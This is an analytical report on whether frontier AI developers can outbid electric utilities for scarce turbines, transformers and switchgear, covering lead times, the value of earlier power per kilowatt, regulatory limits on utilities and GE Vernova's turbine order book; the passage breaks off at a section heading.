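# Whether frontier AI developers can outbid utilities for scarce grid equipment

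## The scarce equipment, its buyers and what "outbidding" means

Training and running large AI models takes a great deal of electricity, and supplying it requires heavy equipment, including turbines to generate it, transformers to change its voltage, and breakers and switchgear to control it. A few manufacturers build most of this equipment, largely to order, and in the past few years orders have far exceeded what their factories can make. Data-center builders are competing for it with electric utilities, which have old equipment to replace and other customers to serve. Yury Dvorkin, a power-systems researcher at Johns Hopkins University, says in *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026) that utilities "have to outbid other buyers", including data-center developers "who can pay a premium for speed".

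Whether frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or SpaceX's AI division) can outbid utilities matters because a national equipment shortage need not hold back the richest buyers. According to the International Energy Agency's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), the leading turbine makers can build 50 to 60 gigawatts (GW) a year. A one-gigawatt data center that generates all its own power needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines, or about 3 percent of a year's output. If a rich company can pay for an earlier place in line, it can have its site on time while other buyers wait, even if turbine production doesn't rise. Otherwise, the biggest training runs will be delayed along with everyone else's projects.

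### From the gas pipe or the power line to the server hall

A training campus is one site whose buildings can work together on a single training run. Campuses of about a gigawatt are now under construction. The Stargate project, led by OpenAI and the investment group SoftBank, has a campus in Abilene, Texas, that should draw 1.2 GW at peak, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026).

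Grid power arrives at the site on a transmission line, commonly at more than 100,000 volts. High-voltage circuit breakers at the entrance cut the current within a fraction of a second when something fails. Large power transformers then lower the voltage to a level that cables can carry around the site. Switchgear (cabinets of smaller breakers, switches and sensors) divides the power among the buildings and isolates faults. In *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026) modelled a conventional layout with 34,500 volts across the campus, 480 volts inside the data hall and another set of transformers between the two.

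The alternative is on-site generation, meaning a power plant at the data center for its own use. In the same model, a gas turbine's generator produces 13,000 to 19,000 volts, and a transformer raises that to the voltage used on the campus. A plant that sells into the grid needs a generator step-up transformer to reach transmission voltage, which is much higher. A campus that makes its own power therefore needs less high-voltage equipment but far more turbines, which also have a queue.

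Heavy-duty gas turbines, used in ordinary large power stations, produce up to several hundred megawatts (MW) each. Aeroderivative turbines are adapted aircraft engines, which are much smaller and reach full output about five minutes after starting. Reciprocating engines, large piston engines of the kind that also drive ships, are smaller still. The IEA puts a turbine's availability at only 85 to 95 percent of the year, while data centers aim for 99.999 percent or better, so a one-gigawatt site needs a lot of spare capacity. It needs less if its units are small, because losing one removes less power. But small units cost more per kilowatt. The IEA assumes $2,500 per kilowatt for 50 MW turbines and $1,450 for 300 MW ones.

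Lead time is the time from a firm order to delivery, and the 2026 figures for heavy-duty turbines agree fairly well. A Mitsubishi Power executive put it at five years in S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026), and Newkirk and colleagues cite waitlists of four to seven years, depending on the model. Small turbines take 18 to 36 months, an expert at EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, told Utility Dive. But buyers can't easily avoid the wait by choosing smaller units. Power Magazine reported record orders in 2025 for turbines under 20 MW, and a backlog for aeroderivative units, which compete with commercial aviation. *The Great Power Up*, a market survey by the law firm Foley & Lardner, reports similar pressure on engine makers such as Wärtsilä and Caterpillar.

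The lead times reported for transformers are less reliable than they look. The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* and Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026) both give 128 weeks as the current average for large power transformers. That is exactly the average Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) gives for the second quarter of 2025, so the figure is more than a year old. Newer estimates for the biggest units are longer, with PwC analysts cited in pv magazine (2026) giving up to four years. Wood Mackenzie's published average for high-voltage breakers dates from the end of 2023, but Newkirk and colleagues (November 2026) still list breakers among the equipment with multi-year backlogs, so the order of magnitude probably holds.

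| Equipment | What it does | Lead time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-duty gas turbine | Generates power in units of up to several hundred MW | About 5 years; 4–7 depending on model | S&P Global; Newkirk and colleagues |
| Small gas turbine, including aeroderivative | Generates power in smaller units | 18–36 months | Utility Dive |
| Large power transformer | Lowers transmission voltage for use on a site | 128 weeks on average (mid-2025); 3–5 years for the biggest units (2026) | Wood Mackenzie; The Next Web |
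| Generator step-up transformer | Raises a power plant's output to transmission voltage | 143 weeks on average (mid-2025) | Wood Mackenzie |
| High-voltage circuit breaker | Cuts the current on a high-voltage line when a fault occurs | 151 weeks on average (end of 2023); still multi-year in 2026 | Wood Mackenzie; Newkirk and colleagues |
| Switchgear | Splits power among buildings and isolates faults | 44 weeks on average (mid-2025); some suppliers full through 2028 | Wood Mackenzie; The Next Web |

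The queue may overstate real demand because, as The Next Web notes, buyers sometimes book capacity with several suppliers at once. Nobody outside the manufacturers can easily tell how much of the demand would disappear if deliveries sped up.

### Who is buying

Regulated utilities buy equipment to serve a fixed territory and recover the cost from customers through rates that state or federal regulators approve. Electric cooperatives serve their own members, mostly in rural areas and on smaller budgets. Independent power producers, which build plants and sell the output, are important buyers too. Private developers organize and fund 88 percent of the large power projects now in development in the United States, by Works in Progress' count.

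Most renewable developers belong to that private group. They don't need gas turbines, but they compete with the other buyers for transformers. According to Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap*, demand for step-up transformers surged after 2019 because of renewable projects, each of which needs one. pv magazine puts the rise at 274 percent by 2025.

The newcomers with the most money are the hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta that own very large fleets of data centers. Capital spending by the largest technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects it to rise another 75 percent in 2026. Google and Meta also train frontier models, so they can directly buy the transformers for their own training runs. Data-center purchases from Hubbell, a maker of electrical equipment, are up 80 percent since 2025, according to Penrod (2026), in *Data center purchases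 of electrical equipment up 80% since 2025*. E&E News' *Data centers to triple US power equipment market to $65B* reports that Wood Mackenzie expects data centers to make up 40 percent of the US power equipment market by 2030, up from under 2 percent at the start of the decade.

OpenAI and Anthropic are in a different position because they rent much of their computing. A landlord or cloud company builds the site, lenders finance it against the payments the AI developer has promised, and the landlord or a contractor orders the transformer. The developer's buying power therefore depends on whether others expect it to make those payments, and their expectations change. The IEA found that the stock-market value of "neo-clouds", companies such as CoreWeave and Oracle that rent out AI computing, rose 110 percent between March and October 2025 and then lost almost all of the gain by February 2026.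 Such unstable backing makes it risky to put down a deposit on a turbine for delivery in 2030, though Google has less of this problem.

### Four ways to outbid

In an auction, outbidding means offering more. Turbines and transformers don't go to auction. Manufacturers sell places in a production schedule, often by way of a slot reservation, a deposit that holds a place before the buyer makes a firm order. A buyer can get ahead of a rival in at least four ways:

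1. It can pay more for the same slot.
2. It can reserve earlier, perhaps at the ordinary price, before it is sure that it will need the machine.
3. It can take over a slot that another buyer holds, by buying the slot, the project that owns it, or the power that the machine will make.
4. It can have a utility buy the equipment on its behalf, and pay through its electricity contract.

Siemens Energy's head of investor relations said in June 2026 that customers pay a premium for faster delivery and that this is "especially visible" in hyperscaler and data-center projects, according to S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026). On the same call, the company said it was "booked out" until fiscal 2028, with 2029 and 2030 filling quickly, so the premium presumably buys mostly a better place among the slots still open. Buyers can also reserve earlier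 if they are willing to tie up money in a project that may never happen. Having more money helps there too, but utilities can do the same, and some already pay to hold factory slots long before a project has approval, according to The Next Web.

A developer that buys through a utility competes with other buyers for equipment, not with that utility. In March 2026, Entergy Louisiana, a regulated utility, announced a deal to supply Meta, which Utility Dive cited as an example of large gas projects going ahead despite the backlog. Entergy and Meta are on the same side of that purchase, and any buyer that loses its place in line because of it is another utility, an independent producer or a buyer abroad. *The supply crunch that could raise your electric bill* (Webb, 2026) describes a paradox in which utilities seek turbines and transformers to serve data centers while data centers seek the same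 equipment themselves.

For turbines, the indirect route may well be bigger. *Global gas turbine demand enters new growth cycle* (Luckow, 2026) reports that US buyers ordered 51 GW of heavy-duty gas turbines in 2025, compared with a twenty-year average below 10 GW. The IEA, which counts about 54 GW of turbine orders for that year, could trace only around 10 percent to plants that would power data centers directly. Another 24 GW came from states with high or fast-growing data-center load. AI doesn't account for all of that 24 GW, since orders also rose sharply in states with few data centers. But counting only AI companies' own orders would miss much of their effect on the market.

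A buyer can benefit from scarce equipment without being the first to reserve it. Global Data Center Hub reports that the oil company Chevron ordered seven large turbines from the manufacturer GE Vernova roughly two years before it signed a twenty-year agreement to sell Microsoft the electricity from them. If outbidding means reserving first, Microsoft lost to Chevron. But the agreement gave Microsoft power from turbines that were due much sooner than any heavy-duty turbines it could have ordered itself on the day it signed, when the wait was several years.

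By contrast, a rich buyer has little to bid on in the queue for permission to connect to the grid. Operators take requests first come, first served and charge almost nothing, as Works in Progress explains, and the median wait for a new power plant had reached 55 months by 2023. Some operators now propose to fast-track favored projects, but they choose them by administrative scoring rather than price. This is one reason developers turn to on-site generation, and so to the market for turbines, where money matters more.

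### Cap, delay and cost

A "shortage" of grid equipment can affect a training run in three ways. It can raise the cost, if the equipment arrives on time but at a higher price. It can cause a delay, if the equipment arrives late and the project goes ahead anyway. Or it can act as a cap, if no price will buy the equipment by a given date and a campus of the planned size therefore cannot run by then.

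Whether equipment caps a campus depends on when the campus must open. Suppose that in December 2026 a developer wants heavy-duty turbines for a gigawatt campus that should open at the end of 2028. A new factory order would arrive around the end of 2031, so that route is capped for that date. If the developer can accept an opening in early 2032, the same order only delays the campus by three years. If it accepts small turbines, they would arrive between mid-2028 and the end of 2029, so it would face a wait of up to a year and a higher capital cost per kilowatt, some 70 percent higher if it goes from 300 MW units to 50 MW ones. To show that equipment caps a campus, one has to show that no route, including substitutes, can deliver the machines by the required date, which is a much stronger claim than that the lead time is five years.

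There is clear evidence of higher costs and delays. Average turbine prices rose from roughly $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt in six months, according to EPRI research reported by Utility Dive. *Supply-chain delays, rising equipment prices threaten power grid* (Bazilian and Baker, 2025) describes two finished data centers in Silicon Valley that could not start work for lack of electrical equipment. Counts of troubled projects are harder to interpret. Goldman Sachs expects only 50 to 60 percent of planned data-center capacity to materialize, according to *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026), but the article also cites labor shortages and local opposition as obstacles, and many planned projects were speculative to begin with.

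National forecasts have a different limitation, which is that data on factory capacity is mostly proprietary. Yao and Dvorkin (2026), in *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion*, therefore compared US needs for transformers, inverters and related equipment with the metal likely to be available for making them. They found no shortfall in 2025 or 2026 and a growing one from 2027. Under high growth in demand, the shortfall reaches 28.5 percent overall and 14.5 percent for grid transformers by 2030. The overall figure ranges from 20 to 37 percent under other assumptions about how much metal the industry can get.

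The model allocates scarce metal first to keeping all classes of equipment in proportion. What remains goes to grid transformers, then to power plant equipment, and last to car chargers and the data centers' own equipment. Price does not affect this order. A market in which data centers pay the most could reverse it, and the national shortfall might then be just as large but affect data centers very little.

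## How much more AI developers can pay than utilities

How much a buyer will pay for an earlier turbine depends on the value of speed, which is what the buyer gains, in dollars per kilowatt, from having power one year earlier. An AI developer gains a year's use of chips that would otherwise have no electricity, while a utility or independent power producer gains a year's output from a power plant. The developer's gain is usually much larger, but how much larger depends on whether one counts the developer's revenue or its profit, and on how early it learns that the power will be late.

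### Pricing a year of delay

Newkirk and colleagues have the most explicit method. They start from the levelized cost of energy, which is a project's lifetime costs divided by the electricity it delivers, with later years discounted. To the costs they add the value of the time that graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) spend waiting for power:

> L(t) = idle GPU-hours in year t × rental price per GPU-hour
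>
> speed-adjusted cost per kWh = Σ [C(t) + O(t) + L(t)] / (1 + r)^(t + 0.5) ÷ Σ E(t) / (1 + r)^(t + 0.5)

Here C is capital cost, O is operating cost, L is lost computing and E is the energy delivered. The discount rate r is 7 percent. Every option runs to the same final year, so a slow option's extra idle years at the start leave it with fewer productive ones.

An H100, a 2022 Nvidia chip still used as a common unit of computing, rents for $2.40 an hour. Newkirk and colleagues treat this price as a floor on the value of an hour of computing, because a company that can't get at least $2.40 of value from an hour on the chip should rent it to someone who can. They think the price probably understates the value to a company that only trains its own models.

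The example is a training facility with 100,000 GPUs and a peak load of about 131 MW. Off-grid solar panels with batteries take two years to build. A grid connection takes two and a half to five years, depending on the state. An off-grid gas plant takes about four years, including three years waiting for the turbine and one year of work that can't start until it arrives. Three years was the fastest delivery any manufacturer had quoted, so the estimate favors gas. With a five-year wait for the turbine, the same plant would take six years.

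Grid power is the cheapest option almost everywhere when only the cost of energy is considered. Off-grid solar in the Permian Basin of West Texas costs 27 cents per kilowatt-hour even with the more efficient direct-current wiring, while industrial customers in East Texas pay less than 6 cents for grid power. When the model also includes lost computing, direct-current solar is the cheapest option in 85 percent of US locations, the grid in 15 percent, and gas in almost none.

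In the run where the gas plant takes three years instead of four, gas becomes the cheapest option in 35 percent of locations, while solar's share falls to 55 percent and the grid's to 9 percent. The price of gas and the price of the plant are the same in both runs, so the whole change comes from the plant taking one year less.

The paper also reports the GPU rental price at which a company would be indifferent between building off-grid solar and waiting for the grid. The median across locations is $1.61 per GPU-hour, ranging from under $1 in the sunniest regions to over $4 in the cloudiest. This threshold doesn't directly give the value of a place in the turbine queue.

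I wouldn't lean hard on the 85 percent.

The model assumes that developers can get hundreds or thousands of acres of land without delay, and that they can buy direct-current equipment that in some cases no one yet makes at scale. It also leaves out the grid upgrades that a large customer may trigger, which makes grid power look better than it should. None of this affects the value of lost computing, which depends only on the number of chips, their rental price and the hours lost.

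### From GPU-hours to dollars per kilowatt

Dividing 100,000 GPUs by 131 MW gives about 763 GPUs per megawatt. If each earned $2.40 an hour for all 8,760 hours in a year, annual revenue would be roughly $16 million per megawatt, or $16,000 per kilowatt.

Other estimates are both lower and higher. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) puts the revenue of an AI cloud at $10–12 billion per gigawatt-year, or $10,000–12,000 per kilowatt. Eight months later, *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) still used about $12 billion for newer chips at a conservative $3 an hour, but reported that large clusters available within months were selling for up to $50 billion.

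One contract makes the higher figure believable. Google is paying SpaceX $920 million a month until June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs and some other hardware, or about $11.50 per GPU-hour, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Computing Capacity for AI* (2026). Newer chips draw more power, and the $12 billion estimate implies about 457 of them per megawatt. At that density, Google's price works out to about $46,000 per kilowatt-year.

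Estimates of the cost to build a new combined-cycle plant, in which a steam turbine runs on the gas turbine's waste heat, center on $2,500 per kilowatt. IEEFA's *The Misguided Stampede To Build Gas Power Plants* (2026) gives that as the minimum for the newest proposals, usually excluding financing and pipelines, and the consultancy E3 (2026) expects it to be the median for plants that open in 2030. BloombergNEF's average for 2025 was $2,157 (EnergyNow, 2026). *Cost to build gas plants has tripled over the last decade* (Kearney, 2026) cites an executive at the investment firm Carlyle who put the cost above $3,000.

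At $16,000 a year, the rent from a kilowatt of computing would pay for a kilowatt of gas plant in about eight weeks. But a campus that makes all its own power needs spare turbines. At the IEA's figure of 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines per gigawatt of data center, the plant costs $3,250–4,250 per kilowatt of computing load, which the rent would cover in 11 to 14 weeks.

Transformers cost far less per kilowatt. Webb reports that their prices are rising too, but manufacturers quote for each large unit and rarely publish what they charge. If a transformer for 300 MW costs $30 million, which is probably well above the going rate, that is $100 per kilowatt, or less than three days' rent. If the lack of that transformer leaves 300 MW of chips without power for a year, the lost rent is $4.8 billion, so price alone is very unlikely to stop an AI developer from buying one.

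A simpler argument, which doesn't depend on rents, is that energy costs little next to hardware, so companies that can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power (Ostrovsky, *What you need to know about AI energy use*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, puts the cost of a gigawatt of AI infrastructure at about $50 billion, according to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). A gas plant with spares would cost 7 to 9 percent of that. If its price doubled, the campus would cost 7 to 9 percent more, which is unwelcome but rarely enough to stop the project.

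An ordinary power producer has much less to gain from getting a turbine early. A study described in Gas Outlook's *Gas plant costs rise* (2026) found that new combined-cycle plants produce electricity at an average cost of $90 per megawatt-hour. A plant that sold its power at that price every hour of the year would take in about $790 per kilowatt before paying for fuel, which is one-twentieth of the developer's rent.

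### How much of it is profit

A developer can't bid all of the rent, however, because it also has to pay Nvidia and cover its other costs. If 25 percent of the rent is left, the value of speed falls from $16,000 to $4,000 per kilowatt, about the cost of an on-site gas plant with its spares.

A 25 percent margin looks reasonable for a middling contract. Cape Fear Advisors put the cost of building AI capacity, spread over five years, at $8.6–11.4 million per megawatt-year. The cloud company Nscale earns an average of $13.45 million per megawatt-year on its contracts, so at the midpoint of those costs it keeps about a quarter of its revenue before paying for electricity and staff. But a five-year contract between the data-center company IREN and Microsoft pays only $9.7 million, which leaves a thin margin at the low end of the cost range and a loss from the midpoint up.

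A developer needs a profit margin of 20 to 27 percent to recover the whole cost of a gas plant with spares from one year's head start. It rarely has to recover that much, because it would have paid the ordinary price for a plant anyway, and only the premium is extra. Its advantage over an ordinary power producer disappears at a lower margin. The producer would earn $790 per kilowatt of turbine from selling electricity, and the developer's profit per kilowatt matches that at a margin of 6 to 8 percent. The true break-even is lower because the producer would have to buy fuel out of the $790.

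Costs don't fall when rents do, so any drop in rents reduces profit by the same amount. With a 25 percent margin at $2.40 an hour, costs are $1.80. A 17 to 19 percent drop in rents would erase the margin advantage over the power producer, and a 25 percent drop would leave no profit.

Drops of that size do happen. In November 2026, multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips fell 30 to 40 percent within weeks, according to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by The Information. The article attributes the drop to new US export controls that left extra chips on the American market, higher financing costs, and bottlenecks in data-center construction. The construction bottlenecks complicate the calculation, because when chips pile up for lack of powered buildings, their rent can fall even as a powered building becomes more valuable.

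Prices didn't fall uniformly either. Elon Musk said SpaceX's prices were falling for deployments of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer but rising for some tightly connected clusters (EconoTimes, *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises*, 2026). Musk is selling the clusters, so his claim warrants some skepticism, but if he is right, the capacity that matters most for frontier training has kept its value best.

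The case is weaker for older chips. In *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, Sarı found a median posted price of $1.60 an hour in November 2026 for chips released from 2020 to 2023. The group includes weaker chips than the H100, so $1.60 probably understates the H100's rent. Still, it is a cent below the median price at which the developer in Newkirk and colleagues' study is indifferent between building solar and waiting for the grid. Their figures are in 2022 dollars, so adjusting for inflation widens the gap slightly.

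Rent may be the wrong measure for companies that sell the output of their own models. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues simulated a cluster of recent Nvidia chips and estimated that, at their list prices, OpenAI or Anthropic could earn over $100 billion per gigawatt-year from it, or $100,000 per kilowatt-year. This estimate is best treated as a ceiling because it assumes that customers keep paying those prices. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips 2026) reports that a price war between the two companies, along with cheap open-source models, has pushed prices down sharply, and that growth in AI spending has slowed even as usage has surged.

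### Chips that wait and chips that come later

The cost of a delay also depends on when the developer learns of it. If the chips are already in the building, their cost is sunk and they lose value every month. The developer then forgoes nearly the full $16,000 per kilowatt, saving only the cost of the unused electricity. It can recover some of the loss by moving the chips to another site, if it has one with spare power.

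If a developer learns of a one-year delay three years ahead, it can buy the chips later and probably get better ones for the same money. The delay then postpones its profit instead of eliminating it. Five years of profit at $4,000 per kilowatt a year are worth about $16,400 per kilowatt today at a 7 percent discount rate. Starting a year later reduces that by about $1,100.

Newkirk and colleagues' formula treats the chips as idle from the first day of construction, so it is close to the first case. That assumption suits a finished data center whose transformer has not arrived, but it fits a turbine order for 2031 much less well because nobody has bought the chips for 2031 yet.

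| Case | Value of one year's speed, per kilowatt |
|---|---|
| Large cluster at the price Google pays SpaceX | About $46,000 |
| H100s at $2.40 an hour, already bought and idle | About $16,000 |
| The same, counting only a 25 percent margin | About $4,000 |
| The same margin, with five years of profit postponed by a year | About $1,100 |
| Ordinary gas plant selling power at $90 per megawatt-hour | At most $790, before fuel |

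The $1,100 figure excludes the risk of losing the customer. Google could terminate its contract if SpaceX didn't provide the chips by September 30, 2026, with a one-month grace period, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026). A supplier that missed such a deadline because a transformer arrived late could lose the whole contract, worth about $30 billion in this case. The figure also excludes what a frontier developer loses if a rival trains a better model first, which may be the largest loss and is the hardest to estimate.

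Developers' purchases suggest that they value speed at well above the lowest figure in the table. Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* describes companies choosing less efficient generators with much higher running costs because they can get them sooner. One company placed a $1.25 billion order with Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power product.

### What limits a utility's bid

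A regulated utility has no comparable windfall to spend, and before it builds a large plant, it usually has to convince state regulators that customers need the plant, which can take many months. Afterwards, regulators can hold a prudence review, in which they examine whether a reasonable manager would have made the same decision with the information available at the time. If they decide that the utility overpaid, its shareholders bear the excess. Regulators also face political pressure over household bills, so a utility that pays extra for speed has to expect to defend that decision in public.

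Yet the same system makes high prices bearable. Once regulators approve a plant, customers repay its cost over decades, plus a return for investors. Suppose a utility pays an extra $500 per kilowatt for a one-gigawatt plant. The extra $500 million, repaid over 30 years at 7 percent, costs customers about $40 million a year. The utility earns a return on that $500 million, so its shareholders may be better off with the more expensive plant. Economists have called this incentive to overinvest the Averch–Johnson effect since the 1960s.

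Utilities' behavior is consistent with this. BloombergNEF found in utility filings that the cost of new gas plants rose 66 percent from 2023 to 2025 (Marshall 2026, *Cost of building US gas plants spikes 66%, report says*). Planned gas capacity grew over the same two years, though an increase that large should have deterred many utilities if price were what held them back. IEEFA, which opposes the rush to gas, expects consumers to pay these costs through either regulated rates or higher market prices.

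The speed of the decision looks like the tighter limit for utilities, though the evidence is indirect because nobody publishes the bids they lose. GridLab's *Gas Turbine Costs Report* (2025), citing an application by two Kentucky utilities for state approval, reports that all three big turbine manufacturers require a fee to reserve a production slot. A utility that waits for approval before paying the fee may lose the slot. If it pays first and regulators then say no, its shareholders could lose the money. Some utilities take that risk, but a technology company's managers can accept it without asking a regulator.

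Price matters more to other buyers. An independent producer has no captive customers to repay a premium, so it can pay only what it expects to recover from selling power. A small cooperative can pass on the cost, but to far fewer people. Either can bid more by signing up a data center as a customer, because the AI developer's money then backs the bid. Such a contract also strengthens a utility's case with its regulators, because it is evidence that someone needs the plant and will pay for it.

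### What limits a developer's bid

The highest estimates of the value of speed come from the shortest contracts. Cape Fear Advisors found that the cloud company CoreWeave earns about $40 million per megawatt-year on contracts of three to six months. Five-year contracts pay $9.7–18.7 million. A turbine ordered today arrives in about five years and runs for decades, so a buyer can't count on earning the short-term price when deciding how much to pay for one.

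Even some of the long contracts can be ended on short notice. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). At the $30–50 million per megawatt-year that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect SpaceX to charge, it would take 12 to 20 months to recover a construction cost of $50 million per megawatt. A lender has to consider the risk that the tenant leaves before then, perhaps as early as month four.

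Richer companies can help finance developers that have weak credit. Google uses its balance sheet to back the construction of data centers for Anthropic, according to Latitude Media's *Inside the AI power wars*, so lenders can rely on Google's credit instead of Anthropic's. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect Nvidia to help finance SpaceX's purchases of its chips. These arrangements let developers bid as if their own credit were strong, but several would lose buying power at once if Google or Nvidia became more cautious.

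Investors have already become less patient. Phillips describes a sharp sell-off in AI-related shares during 2026 and expects rising borrowing costs to make AI more expensive to provide. Brokers told The Information that some AI startups are quietly trying to rent out servers they no longer need (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*).

A developer's financial advantage is therefore greatest for equipment that can arrive within a year or two, while it has chips it can't yet power and customers are paying scarcity prices. For equipment delivered in the 2030s, the advantage depends on what investors believe about future AI revenue. A utility, by contrast, expects that it will still have most of its current customers in 2031 and that regulators will let it charge them for the plant.

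## How manufacturers allocate production slots, and at what price

A buyer that wants a new heavy-duty gas turbine in 2031 has to start paying for it now. GE Vernova was already taking reservations for 2031 deliveries in July 2026, according to *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026). The company tells investors how many gigawatts it has sold, roughly who bought them and how prices have moved. It says much less about individual contracts, so it is harder to find out what any one buyer paid to get ahead of another.

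### From deposit to delivery

A buyer usually starts by signing a slot reservation agreement and paying a deposit. At an investor conference in March 2026, GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, said that customers had often put down 20 to 25 percent of the turbine contract price (GE Vernova, 2026). The deposit secures delivery in a given period, even if the buyer doesn't yet have a construction contractor or an assured gas supply. Data-center customers in particular may not have chosen a site.

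A reservation that isn't tied to a site is useful to a company with many projects. A hyperscaler planning campuses in three states can reserve turbines first and decide later which campus needs them most. A utility planning a single plant is left with a slot it can't use if the project fails.

A reservation becomes a firm order 6 to 18 months later, and the interval is getting longer as customers reserve further ahead. The timing depends on the project's readiness, not on price. On its July earnings call, GE Vernova (2026) said it books an order only when the project has a firm path to meeting its schedule, including pipelines and a construction contractor. The reservation apparently also fixes the price, since Strazik could say in March how much more the reserved turbines would cost than those already on order.

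Buyers also have to wait after delivery. Strazik said in March that heavy-duty turbines arrive in about three years but can't enter service for about five, which may explain why published lead times differ so much. In July, he said that turbines shipped in 2030 and 2031 would start operating in 2032 and 2033.

Reserving early is cheap for anyone who can borrow easily. Suppose, for illustration, that the turbines for a one-gigawatt plant cost $1 billion. The deposit would be $200–250 million, and interest on it at 7 percent would cost $14–18 million a year, or $14–18 per kilowatt. Even the lowest estimate of what a developer gains from a year's head start is about sixty times that annual cost, though the larger risk is losing the deposit.

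The contracts are private, so it isn't clear how much of the deposit a buyer gets back if it withdraws. A buyer that would lose all of a 25 percent deposit should still go ahead as long as the turbine is worth more to it than the remaining 75 percent of the price. Turbines would have to lose a quarter of their value before many such buyers withdrew. If deposits are partly refundable, a smaller drop would be enough.

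If a buyer withdraws while prices are rising, the manufacturer loses little because it can resell the slot for more. A buyer that wants to sell its slot to another company presumably needs the manufacturer's consent, because the manufacturer has agreed on a design and a payment schedule with that buyer. A simpler way to avoid this requirement is to sell the company or project that holds the reservation.

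### GE Vernova's order book

GE Vernova had 83 GW of gas turbines under contract at the end of 2025, up from 62 GW three months earlier, according to the January earnings call published by MarketBeat (2026). The total reached 100 GW by the end of March, as GE Vernova (2026) reported on its April call, and 116 GW by the end of June. These totals combine firm orders with reservations, and reservations have made up more than half since the end of 2025.

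The latest figures are less complete. ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026), a Russian summary of a Datacenter Dynamics report, puts GE Vernova's new turbine contracts at 52 GW for the first nine months of 2026. The company had signed 41 GW of that by the end of June, which leaves about 11 GW for the third quarter. If it also shipped the 5 GW it had planned, it had roughly 122 GW under contract at the end of September.

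| Quarter | Firm orders at end (GW) | Reservations at end (GW) | Total (GW) | Signed in quarter (GW) | Shipped in quarter (GW) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 40 | 43 | 83 | 24 | About 3 (implied) | MarketBeat; GE Vernova |
| Q1 2026 | 44 | 56 | 100 | 21 | About 4 | GE Vernova; GE Vernova |
| Q2 2026 | 53 | 63 | 116 | 20 | 3 | GE Vernova |
| Q3 2026 | – | – | About 122 (estimate) | About 11 | About 5 (planned) | ServerNews; GE Vernova |

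The much-quoted $197 billion backlog for the same date, reported in *GE Vernova Beats, Raises Guidance and Buys Trench Group* (Phillips, 2026), covers the whole company. Nearly half is for services, and the rest includes grid equipment and wind turbines, so the figure can't be used to judge how long the turbine queue is.

Customers now normally reserve turbines before placing firm orders. In the second quarter, they converted 10 GW of reservations into firm orders, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026). Reservations still grew by 7 GW, so customers must have made about 17 GW of new ones. Only about 3 GW of the quarter's 20 GW of new contracts therefore went straight to firm orders.

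The totals also imply that hardly anyone gave up a slot in the first half of 2026, unless GE Vernova subtracts withdrawals before it reports new contracts. Adding 20 GW to the initial 100 and subtracting the 3 that shipped gives 117. The company reported 116, and rounding could explain the difference. The first quarter balances about as well. The low number of cancellations is weak evidence against the view that the queue is full of speculative orders, though most of these reservations are too recent for the buyers to have had to decide whether to keep them.

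Shipments are small by comparison. GE Vernova made about 3 GW of turbines a quarter until mid-2026 and planned to make 5 GW a quarter from July, or 20 GW a year. It aims for 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. If output in 2029 falls between those targets, it will make 98 to 104 GW from 2027 through 2030. ServerNews reports that the company now expects to have at least 130 GW under contract at the end of 2026, about as much as it plans to make from 2027 through 2031. Some slots in that period are still open, and some contracts may be for later years, but a new customer can't expect many choices.

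GE Vernova announced the 30 GW target in July. It adds 6 GW to the rate planned for 2028, enough turbines for about four one-gigawatt campuses that make all their own power. The company expects to reach the target in its existing factories. Customers' down payments are paying for the expansion, so the deposits that buyers compete to put down also help create more slots.

Earlier in the year, turbine slots were easier to get than talk of a sold-out market suggested. In January, GE Vernova had about 10 GW left for 2029. By April, it had about 10 GW left for 2029 and 2030 combined, because many customers had chosen 2030 even though 2029 was still available. Strazik said on the company's call that 2030 suited their construction schedules better, and that turbine delivery didn't determine the schedule of many projects. A turbine maker has an interest in saying so, but customers did pass over earlier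 slots, which they wouldn't have done if they had all been able to use a turbine as soon as it arrived.

Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power are also taking orders for around 2030, but not all manufacturers sell equally far ahead. On GE Vernova's April call, a Goldman Sachs analyst said that one of GE Vernova's biggest competitors, which he didn't name, was not taking orders beyond 2030 because it wanted to be sure its suppliers could deliver. GE Vernova said it would sell slots for 2031 and later. Neither a rich buyer nor a utility can reserve a slot at the ordinary premium for a year the manufacturer hasn't opened for sale.

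Buyers also have more suppliers than they used to. ServerNews lists a report that the South Korean manufacturer Doosan Enerbility has overtaken Siemens Energy in US turbine orders. A newcomer can offer slots for delivery dates that the established companies sold out long ago.

### Who holds the slots
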